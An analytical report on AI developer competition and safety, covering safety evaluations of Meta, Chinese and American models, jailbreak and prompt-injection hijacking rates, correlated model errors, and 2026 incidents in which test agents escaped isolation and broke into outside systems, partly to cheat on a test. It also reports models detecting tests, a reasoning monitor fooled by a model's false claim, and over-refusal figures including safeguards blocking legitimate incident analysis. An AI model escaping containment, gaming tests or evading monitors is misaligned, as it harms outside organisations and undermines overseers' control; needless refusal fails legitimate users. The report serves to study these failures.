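Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is more than 150 pages long and is dated 28 April, 20 days after the model's launch. Meta concluded that without safeguards the model probably posed a "high risk" of helping with chemical or biological weapons, so its framework required protections before release. The table shows some of the results, along with Meta's own measurements of its competitors.

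| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused hazardous biology requests (higher is safer) | 98.0% | 75.4% | 95.4% | 59.2% |
| Gave in to attempts to obtain help with cyberattacks (lower is safer) | 9.0% | 59.0% | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Gave in to a persistent attacker over several turns (lower is safer) | 44.6% | 37.6% | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| Carried out harmful multi-step tasks (lower is safer) | 26.0% | 10.2% | 8.2% | 21.6% |
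| Obeyed malicious instructions hidden in its material (lower is safer) | 11.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% |

Muse Spark did very well at refusing direct requests but badly as an agent. Meta points out that its assistant couldn't yet use the kind of outside tools that most of the agent tests rely on. Meta also chose the tests, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an outsider's. But a company that only wanted to look good would probably have left out the last two rows.

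Apollo Research tested the model independently and found that it recognized tests as tests more often than any model Apollo had seen before. That makes good scores harder to trust, since a model might behave better when it detects a test. Meta checked 20 evaluations for this effect and found some change in behavior in three, none of which tested for dangerous capabilities.

Meta did this work while it was behind its competitors. Muse Spark, for example, solved 65.4% of the challenges in a standard hacking test, compared with 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta repeated the evaluation for Muse Spark 1.1 in July, again found "high risk" before safeguards, and again released the model with protections (*Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, 2026).

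Not all of the record is reassuring. By the time Zuckerberg mentioned the delayed Muse model in September, a Meta model had hacked another company and Meta had resumed releasing open-weight models. Muse Spark's scores for refusing biology requests come from Meta's complete system, which includes filters that anyone who downloads a model can leave out.

### DeepSeek and other Chinese developers

In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by China's AI Industry Alliance, which cover safety teams, adversarial testing and transparency. The signatories have not published much about safety, however. DeepSeek's safety evaluation of its R1 model appeared with a paper in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after it released the model. More recently, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has set up an alignment and preparedness team,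 according to Tom's Hardware.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested three DeepSeek models in September 2025. With widely available jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), the models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and other restricted uses in 95–100% of tests, compared with 5–12% for American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. DeepSeek's models were also much easier to hijack with planted instructions that made them work for an attacker instead of the user. CAISI's comparison group included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, so openness alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

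A newer Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did better. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released it with open weights in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of 31 published hijacking attacks worked on it, and that it refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even with a jailbreak. But when CAISI gave it 10 tasks that involved building working exploits step by step, it never refused. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. Z.ai had reported no results for cyber capabilities, hijacking or safeguards.

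These comparisons are fair to users but less fair to Z.ai, which trained the model. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, without any filters Z.ai may use in its online service, while the American models had their filters on. CAISI also has a mission to advance American leadership in AI, though it credited GLM-5.2's good results. The scores don't cover copies modified to remove refusals.

The same concern applies to Kimi K3, a stronger model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 32% on a test of exploit development, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but did not achieve the most serious result, running code of its own choice, on any of the 41 tasks. The best models in the comparison did so on an average of 20 tasks, according to TechInformed. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

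Estimates of how far these developers trail the American frontier vary with the model and the measure.

| What the estimate covers | Date | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall ability (CAISI) | April 2026 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, overall ability (CAISI) | June 2026 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, cyber ability (CAISI) | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Best open-weight models (Mozilla) | September 2026 | Just over 4 months |

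The DeepSeek figure comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Each lag for GLM-5.2 is the time between its release and that of the American model it matched. The gap may not be closing as steadily as the list suggests, because Mozilla and CAISI used different methods and familiar tests may overstate the followers' abilities. On a public programming benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%, but on a private CAISI test the scores were 42% and 78%.

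Even an eight-month lag is short if a capability is dangerous. If the leading developers took a year to find a reliable safeguard against a new kind of misuse, then by these estimates a model with the same ability and removable safeguards would be available to everyone before the safeguard was ready.

### New companies with a safety brand

Anthropic is the clearest example of an entrant that raised standards. In the first years after its founding in 2021, it published constitutional AI and the first safety framework. Other developers later drew on both. Anthropic also became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors, though it initially tried to avoid adding to the competition. It had a working version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back until March 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022.

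Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024 and announced that safe superintelligence would be the company's only product. This was supposed to protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. By April 2025 investors had valued the company at $32 billion, but by the end of that year it had released no model and published no safety framework.

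A company like this doesn't have to rush to meet a launch date. But it offers no practices for rivals to copy or safer product for customers to buy, and it still competes with other developers for researchers, chips and investment. If it has made important progress on safety, outsiders won't benefit until it shares the results. The public evidence from its first 18 months suggests that it added a competitor and did little to raise other developers' standards.

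Thinking Machines Lab, launched in 2025 by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, promised to share safety methods and code for alignment research. Its first product was a tool for customizing open-weight models, which helps researchers but could also help people remove safeguards. LawZero, a nonprofit launched the same year by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to build an AI system that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own and could act as a check on other companies' agents. Because LawZero isn't trying to sell a rival chatbot, it could raise standards without adding much commercial pressure, if its method works and developers choose to use it.

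### Position, beliefs, size and law

| Developer | What it promised | What it published | How its models tested | What it gained or lost | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Seoul commitments, safety framework | Grok 4 card six weeks late, regular cards since | Refused about three in five worrying biology tasks (own figures) | More users, then bans and lawsuits | Fuller documents, some limits on images |
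| Meta | Seoul commitments, safety framework | Muse Spark report 20 days after launch | Strong on refusals, weak as an agent (own figures) | No clear effect on sales | New framework and much more detailed testing |
| DeepSeek | Chinese industry commitments | R1 safety evaluation after eight months, no framework | Almost always gave in to common jailbreaks in 2025 | Wide use of its free models | No clear improvement |
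| Z.ai | Seoul and Chinese industry commitments | No framework or safeguard results for GLM-5.2 | Better than other Chinese models, behind American ones on biology | Rapid growth | Stronger resistance to hijacking than its Chinese peers |
| Safe Superintelligence | To build only safe superintelligence | No framework by the end of 2025 | No public model by the end of 2025 | $32 billion valuation | No visible change by the end of 2025 |

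Challengers generally publish and test less than the leaders, but both groups have published reports late. Grok 4's model card was six weeks late and Muse Spark's report almost three, while OpenAI took more than 12 weeks to publish one for GPT-4o. The larger difference is that the leading American companies all have detailed frameworks and regularly report tests for catastrophic risks, whereas DeepSeek and Z.ai do not.

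Being behind explains some of this, though xAI fits that explanation poorly. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* reports that at launch Grok 4 scored 38.6% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test, compared with 26.9% for the best Google model and 24.9% for OpenAI's o3. These were xAI's own results, but if the company believed them, it thought it was ahead on that test when it skipped the system card. It still had far fewer customers than its leading rivals, which may matter more to a company deciding whether to be permissive. Meta became more careful even though it was behind in both capability and reputation among AI developers.

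The founder's beliefs better explain the difference between xAI and Meta. In The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, a former employee says Musk regarded safety measures as censorship and pushed for a less restricted model. Someone can fear superintelligence and still dislike chatbots that refuse to answer. Former employees have their own grievances, but this account is consistent with xAI advertising its model as lightly restricted.

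The cost of safety testing matters most for smaller developers. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, so a testing program as large as Meta's would take a noticeable share of its budget. A lack of money can't explain why xAI had only a few people working on safety, since it was building some of the world's largest data centers at the time.

Legal requirements best explain the timing of xAI's improvements. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe. It requires developers to publish a framework and to post a report before offering a new frontier model to others (Mayer Brown, 2025). xAI (2025) dated its new framework 31 December, the day before the law took effect. Musk ran the company before and after the improvements, so a change in the founder's beliefs is unlikely to explain them.

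The company remained reluctant to disclose information. Two days before that date, it sued to block another California law, which requires developers to describe their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Yet in August 2026 it published its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (SpaceXAI, 2026), on a form the European Union requires. The framework xAI (2026) adopted in June also follows the EU's code of practice.

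SB 53 probably influenced Meta too, since the law covers it and Meta published its new framework three months after the law took effect. But Meta's report is much more detailed than the law requires, and two other causes seem likely. In 2025 Meta hired many researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who would have brought those companies' testing habits with them. Its model had also become capable enough to reach the "high risk" level in its own framework, so Meta had to carry out what the framework promised.

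Since 2023, Chinese law has required companies that offer chatbots to the public in China to control illegal and politically sensitive content, but it has no equivalent of SB 53's duty to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. This could explain why Chinese models reliably refuse some requests but still help build exploits, although DeepSeek and Z.ai also differ from Meta in size and in how they release their models.

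The limits on Grok's images are the best evidence for distinguishing legal pressure from competition. In January, xAI blocked some images only where they were illegal. *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reported that in October xAI stopped people in the UK from making or viewing pornographic content in the separate Grok app. A company trying to match its rivals' standards or win back offended customers would have had little reason to apply these limits only in certain places.

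## Did rival developers check one another or fail alike?

Laws seem to have changed xAI's behavior more than its rivals did. But people who favor having many developers also expect rivals to find one another's mistakes and to make different mistakes.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. They published the results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its outer safety filters so the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

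Anthropic relied mostly on an auditing agent, a version of Claude that invents a situation and plays the user in a long conversation with the model under test. Claude then scored more than 1,000 conversations per model. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often went along with plainly harmful requests, such as planning an attack on a sporting event, if their standing instructions encouraged it. Claude Opus 4 did some of the same things but resisted more. OpenAI's o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's best models on most tests, though it wrongly refused harmless requests in about 4% of extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Every model except o3 was somewhat prone to flattery, and Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were the most likely to end up encouraging users who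 seemed delusional.

OpenAI (2025) ran different tests and found that the Claude models were very good at keeping to a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. In tests of whether models make up facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's two models answered more but also made up more. On tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, and Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off.

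Anthropic had a commercial reason to find fault with o3 but praised it, which makes its report more believable. The comparisons were still rough. Anthropic used software built for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of conversations. One of OpenAI's tests replayed attacks that people had developed against OpenAI's own models, so it could easily have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. All six models were already on sale, so neither company could have stopped a release that worried it.

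It is hard to find a specific fix that either company made because of the other's results. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings mostly matched its own existing research priorities, and pointed to improvements in GPT-5, which it had launched before the results came out. Anthropic said it had learned about its models' limitations and improved its tests.

There is no clear public record of a second round. Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take a lot of organizing. They thought that publishing test materials would reach more people. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool, with results for 14 models from several developers. Any developer can use it on a rival's public model without asking first.

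### Criticism, shared warnings and joint papers

Public criticism from rivals takes less effort than a joint evaluation, but critics have less information. The researchers who complained about Grok 4's missing system card couldn't establish what tests xAI had run, though their complaints may have led xAI to publish the card sooner.

Developers also exchange some information privately. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Outsiders can't tell how often members share information or whether a warning has ever led a developer to change a release.

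Joint research is easier to judge. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations published a paper on chains of thought, the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. They warned that changes in training could make this reasoning less useful for catching misbehavior, and asked developers to track whether it remained readable. That October, another group with members from the same three companies attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and planted instructions. They got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the defenses' inventors had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. This is a good example of the scrutiny that supporters of competition hope for, but any capable researcher could have attacked these defenses because they were published.

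### What antitrust law allows

Under US antitrust law, developers run much less legal risk by sharing a warning about a security flaw than by agreeing to slow down. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But in December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. That left less official advice on cases in between, such as two developers promising not to release a model until it passes a shared test.

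In 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays a Bloomberg report, it would let them share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the proposal had gone into the annual defense bill, but Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, describes only an attempt to add it. The exemption, as Bloomberg describes it, would protect companies that warn one another but would not clearly protect companies that agree to a delay.

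Developers disagree about how much antitrust protection they need. Amodei asked for a limited waiver covering safety coordination. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't require one. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. By 7 October the Trump administration was describing the industry's bid for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown as "moat-digging" (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Six weeks later, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether existing law could handle an agreement to slow down.

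Developers rarely test one another's models, and antitrust law doesn't explain why. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models openly without an antitrust exemption. Cost and trade secrets seem to be bigger obstacles, though antitrust law may well discourage developers from slowing down together.

### How often models make the same mistake

A second developer's model is a more useful check on the first developer's if it makes different mistakes. Multiple-choice exams are a convenient way to measure this, because two models that both get a question wrong can still choose different wrong answers.

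Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analyzed 349 models from Hugging Face's public leaderboard and 71 from another leaderboard, HELM. They also had 20 models judge how well résumés matched jobs. For every pair of models on each leaderboard, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the Hugging Face questions, random choices would have matched 12.7% of the time, and every pair matched more often than that. On HELM, 97.5% of pairs matched more often than chance. The average agreement on one of the leaderboards was 60%.

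Models from the same developer, with the same underlying architecture or of similar size agreed more often, and two closely related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. More accurate models also tended to share their errors, even when different companies had built them. Frontier models are the most accurate, so they may be worse at checking one another than weaker models would be. Flaws in the exams may account for some of the shared errors, though. A very accurate model is marked wrong mainly on questions that are ambiguous or have a mistake in the answer key, and another accurate model will be marked wrong on those too.

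The agreement rate matters most to someone who relies on disagreement between models to catch errors. Suppose a hospital asks two models the same question, with four possible answers, and a doctor reviews the case whenever the models disagree. When both are wrong, they will disagree two times in three if each chooses at random among the three wrong answers. If they instead agree 60% of the time, the doctor sees only 40% of these errors.

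But agreement on wrong answers doesn't measure how often both models are wrong. An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), has some evidence on that. All 37 models tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. If their errors had been independent, the chance of all 37 missing any one question would have been less than one in 100 million, even if every model had got 60% of the questions wrong. However, differences in difficulty between questions are enough to make errors cluster.

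A small follow-up, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four got six of the questions wrong, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to give it confidently. One comparison included only 12 shared wrong answers and wasn't statistically significant, so the follow-up is weak support for the larger study.

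In the earlier example, three independent reviewers all missed a dangerous flaw only 2.7% of the time. The exam results suggest that AI reviewers would all miss it much more often. They don't show how much more often, because spotting a flaw in a safety test isn't much like choosing an answer on an exam. The results are also less relevant to human reviewers, who may notice things that every model misses. However, developers increasingly use AI reviewers, as Anthropic did when it had Claude audit OpenAI's models.

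### The accidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, in an attempt to cheat on the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI realized its agents were responsible on 20 July, when it asked for help canceling some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already canceled them. OpenAI publicly identified itself as the source the next day (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

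OpenAI could have found the problem much sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but staff decided the test didn't need to stop. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents getting onto the internet without permission.

Having several developers did help the victim, Hugging Face. It wanted AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack and first tried Anthropic's Claude models, but their safeguards blocked the work. Hugging Face then turned to an open-weight model from Z.ai, according to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). If every model on the market had used Anthropic's safeguards, Hugging Face would have had a harder time defending itself. The episode supports Zuckerberg's case for wide access, though an attacker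 could also have used the Z.ai model.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model broke into a real organization, the earliest in April. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed the break-ins. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed.

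All four happened in tests built by Irregular, an Israeli contractor with about 45 employees. Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. Irregular's tests also led models from OpenAI, Meta and Google to break into outside systems. OpenAI's case was separate from the Hugging Face breach, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*

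Irregular says that the cases at all four developers were one issue. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that they therefore reveal more about how companies manage a supplier than about four companies separately losing control of their models. That is right about the internet connection, so these cases don't count as four independent failures. The developers had different models but bought tests from the same small company. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected.

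The shared contractor explains only part of what happened, because the models also attacked what they found. Anthropic at first mainly blamed the false information it had given the models. After a closer study, it concluded that they had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. When researchers edited the record of the worst case to make the real-world setting clearer, the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the Hugging Face breach, which didn't depend on a contractor's mistake, OpenAI's agents also broke into somebody else's systems while pursuing a test goal. So developers probably share a weakness in how they train agents, though a few accidents aren't enough to show how common it is.

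Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three cases it had studied in depth. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably. But another kind, an AI that reviews a model's reasoning afterward, missed the worst case because it accepted the model's mistaken claim that everything was simulated.

### Who found the failures

| Failure | When it happened | Who raised the alarm | How the public learned |
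|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face, the victim | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
| Three break-ins by Anthropic's models | From April | Anthropic, on 23–24 July | Anthropic, 30 July |
| A fourth break-in by an Anthropic model | January | Anthropic, in August | Anthropic, September |
| OpenAI's case in Irregular's tests | May, according to Constantin | Irregular, in late July | OpenAI, August |
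| Meta's case | May, according to Constantin | Irregular, in late July | Meta, early August |
| Google's three break-ins | May, according to Constantin | Irregular, in late July | Bloomberg, 18 September, confirmed by Google |

No competitor found any of these failures by examining a rival's model, but one company's disclosure gave the others a reason to look. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's statement and told Irregular what it had found on 27 July. Irregular says it told the relevant developers in late July, so the warnings to Meta and Google may have resulted from Anthropic's search. A monopolist would have had no rival's disclosure to learn from. However, these discoveries began with a victim that happened to be very good at security, and they depended on OpenAI admitting what its agents had done.

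Competition also gave companies a reason to play down their failures. Anthropic's July report listed ways its incidents compared well with OpenAI's, including that they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic later acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed. Google knew about its break-ins roughly seven weeks before the public did.

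Outside organizations were rarely the first to find failures, though the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own testing of an Anthropic model. They contributed more by studying known failures. The independent research firms METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face breach. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7–13 July, which left out the warnings OpenAI had missed in May and June.

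Evaluators have also disagreed with a developer that gave them access to private data. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered the danger of AI automating its own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but said those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Rival developers did not have the private data needed to make that argument.

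Anthropic attached conditions to this access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR, though it removed nothing. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

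Independent bodies therefore did most of the detailed checking, and competition limited how much of it they could publish. Relying on a few evaluators is also risky, as Irregular's mistake shows. METR now studies both OpenAI and Anthropic, so if its methods miss a danger at one company, they may well miss it at the other.

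## Does a safety-minded leader speed up the race?

A company can speed up its rivals without revealing any secrets by selling a better model than theirs. If Anthropic's example makes other developers more careful but its products make them rush, the net effect on safety is the benefit of the added care minus the harm from rushing.

### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training Claude to use computers, and left in the late summer of 2026. He wrote in a letter to former colleagues, published that November and updated on 1 December, that he left partly because he was no longer confident the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

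Zarkesh's argument starts from Anthropic's good intentions. If Anthropic's staff believe they are more likely than their competitors to do good, keeping the company ahead looks altruistic. It then becomes easier to compromise on a safety principle that threatens the company's lead. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before Anthropic would risk falling behind.

A developer that stays ahead puts pressure on its competitors. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has accelerated the race by improving the best models, giving Chinese developers strong models to distill, and pushing OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement.

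Finally, Zarkesh worries that Anthropic has an incentive to keep a low opinion of its competitors, especially OpenAI. A company that races because it doesn't trust anyone else to lead has less excuse for racing if the others turn out to be fairly careful. Employees have a similar incentive, because it is painful to consider that work they are proud of may have done harm. They may then see a rival's safety measure as a tactic. Such distrust makes it harder to agree on a slowdown, since even with outside evaluators each company would have to trust the others to keep to the spirit of the deal. Zarkesh also believes Anthropic's hawkish view of China has hampered international cooperation.

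Zarkesh calls OpenAI's publication of its perplexity scores "a true olive branch", because developers guard such figures closely and OpenAI had no assurance that others would do the same. He also accepts that OpenAI may favor a perplexity-based limit out of self-interest. A safety proposal can be both sincere and self-serving, so a rival looking for bad faith will usually find some evidence of it. Amodei, at least, welcomed the measure.

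Zarkesh credits Anthropic with setting important precedents for transparency, publishing valuable research, working with politicians on regulation and doing an enormous amount to make people aware of AI's risks. He considers the embedded evaluators, the training delay and the transfer of researchers to safety work meaningful sacrifices. Faisal (2026) reports in *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* that Zarkesh wants Amodei and Altman to talk to each other directly, and that Anthropic declined to comment on the letter.

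As a former insider, Zarkesh is a good source on what Anthropic would give up to stay in front. He has talked to many people at other developers since he left, but he is a weaker source on how much Anthropic sped up OpenAI and Google.

### From holding Claude back to leading

According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research (work that makes models better at tasks in general). It then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He arrived too late to see the early years himself, but Anthropic's public statements roughly fit the later part of his account.

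The clearest early statement on this question is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023). Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish its capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It used the first Claude for safety research in 2022 and offered it to customers only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

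Anthropic also said it needed powerful models because some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods, including constitutional AI, work only on large models. If large models are very dangerous, researchers would probably need large models to prove it. Anthropic did not want to speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but it feared that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

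As Matuschak objected in his notes, *Anthropic*, the essay doesn't discuss the enormous incentives founders, funders and employees would have to accelerate, or how other developers would react to what Anthropic did. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, thought OpenAI and Anthropic were already speeding up progress by racing each other.

Anthropic's September 2023 scaling policy tied the company's pace to its safeguards but set no limit based on how its models compared with anyone else's. When Anthropic announced Claude 3 in March 2024, it described being at the frontier of AI development as "the most effective way to steer its trajectory". By November 2026, Amodei was arguing that the race to the top works better for the leading company, while granting that being ahead speeds up the field.

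Anthropic's attitude to being ahead has changed. In 2022, having a model better than anything on the market was a reason for it to wait. It still sometimes waits, as it did with Mythos, but it now also treats its lead as the source of its influence. Amodei says the theory behind Anthropic "remains the same today", and that may be true of its aim, which is still to influence other developers.

### Whether Claude 3 broke a promise

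The Claude 3 announcement surprised people who believed Anthropic had agreed not to push the frontier. One was Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder who had invested in Anthropic. According to a forum post titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Amodei had given him the impression that the company was committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch".

The writer Gwern had a similar memory. In *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, a LessWrong discussion of the launch, he described a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. He understood Amodei to mean that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for its own safety research but release only second-best ones, catching up only after someone else had raised the public standard.

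An Anthropic employee in the same discussion disagreed. Before joining, he had understood that Anthropic's strategy was to think carefully about when to release models and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety research, with no rule against improving on the best models available. Another staff member, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, had said that Anthropic wanted to avoid "making things worse (advancing capabilities, race dynamics, etc)", which is a goal but not a specific promise.

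Nobody in these discussions cited a public promise by Anthropic to stay behind its competitors. Even *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, which criticizes Anthropic for not clearing up the confusion, describes the understanding as "not a hard public commitment". The 2023 essay expressed a wish not to speed up progress, and the scaling policy promised safeguards. Any further promise Anthropic made was private, and Moskovitz and Gwern remembered it somewhat differently.

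Claude 3 also probably would not have broken the private version. Anthropic mainly compared it with the original GPT-4, which was a year old. The newer GPT-4 Turbo scored higher than Claude 3 Opus, the largest Claude 3 model, on every benchmark for which the LessWrong participants found results for both. One participant also tested the models on 267 word puzzles, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 and Opus 27.3. Opus may have been the best model on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but nobody had GPT-4 Turbo's results on it. Anthropic did mention GPT-4 Turbo's higher scores in a footnote.

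One critic in the discussion thought Anthropic had misled people whether or not Claude 3 was better than its competitors. If it wasn't, the announcement was misleading, and if it was, Anthropic had done what it had led people to believe it wouldn't do. The critic also pointed to a leaked investor presentation in which Anthropic said the companies with the best models of 2025–26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Gwern replied that this was consistent with what he had heard, because a company can build a large lead without releasing its best model. Others doubted that investors would put billions of dollars into a company that planned to sell only second-best products.

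The evidence suggests that Anthropic more likely let people believe it was holding back than broke a definite promise. That belief probably helped it recruit people who didn't want to join a race. A rival would still have been unwise to slow down because of it, since Anthropic had never said publicly what holding back required.

### Would rivals have moved just as fast?

Anthropic's most basic reply is that powerful AI is coming whether or not the company takes part. In a passage quoted by kouteiheika, a skeptical Hacker News commenter, Anthropic calls its position a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others.

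Even if an advance will happen anyway, a developer can make it happen sooner. Anthropic's founders had already shown that a small group can affect the pace. Several of them had worked out scaling laws, which describe how a model improves as its developer adds data and computing power. In *Core views*, Anthropic says the same team led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. This work predates Anthropic, so founding the company didn't cause it, but it is harder to argue in light of it that the founders' later work made no difference to the pace.

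A strong competitor might even slow the leader down. bhauth's *Anthropic AI made the right call* (2024) defended the Claude 3 release, arguing that a monopoly on the best AI would give OpenAI a lot of pricing power. A second good model reduces that power, which should make the next round of investment in OpenAI less attractive. A participant in the LessWrong discussion doubted that Anthropic had made it any harder for OpenAI to raise money. Lower prices can also attract more customers, so total spending on AI could grow even as each developer's profit margin shrinks.

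bhauth's argument addresses whether the release did harm, which is a separate matter from whether it broke an understanding. A commenter on *Anthropic AI made the right call* complained that it left out the main criticism, which was about honesty.

Anthropic's other reply is that it needs to be at the front to study dangerous models and to influence other developers. The research reasons in *Core views* are convincing, but they only justify having a powerful model rather than selling it, and Anthropic studied Claude for months without selling it. However, a company that never sells its best work may be unable to pay for the next model. That is a good argument for staying close to the leaders but a weaker one for overtaking them, particularly since Amodei thinks the race to the top still works to some extent from behind.

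A critic in *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3* feared that a company determined to stay ahead would make the "exact same decisions as people who are not safety conscious". The critic listed steps Anthropic could take while still competing, including seeking an agreement with other developers to slow down and calling for governments to enforce a worldwide pause. Two and a half years later, Amodei took up a version of the first suggestion, though he still opposes a pause.

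### What changes of lead can show

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single index of capability. The lead on this index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

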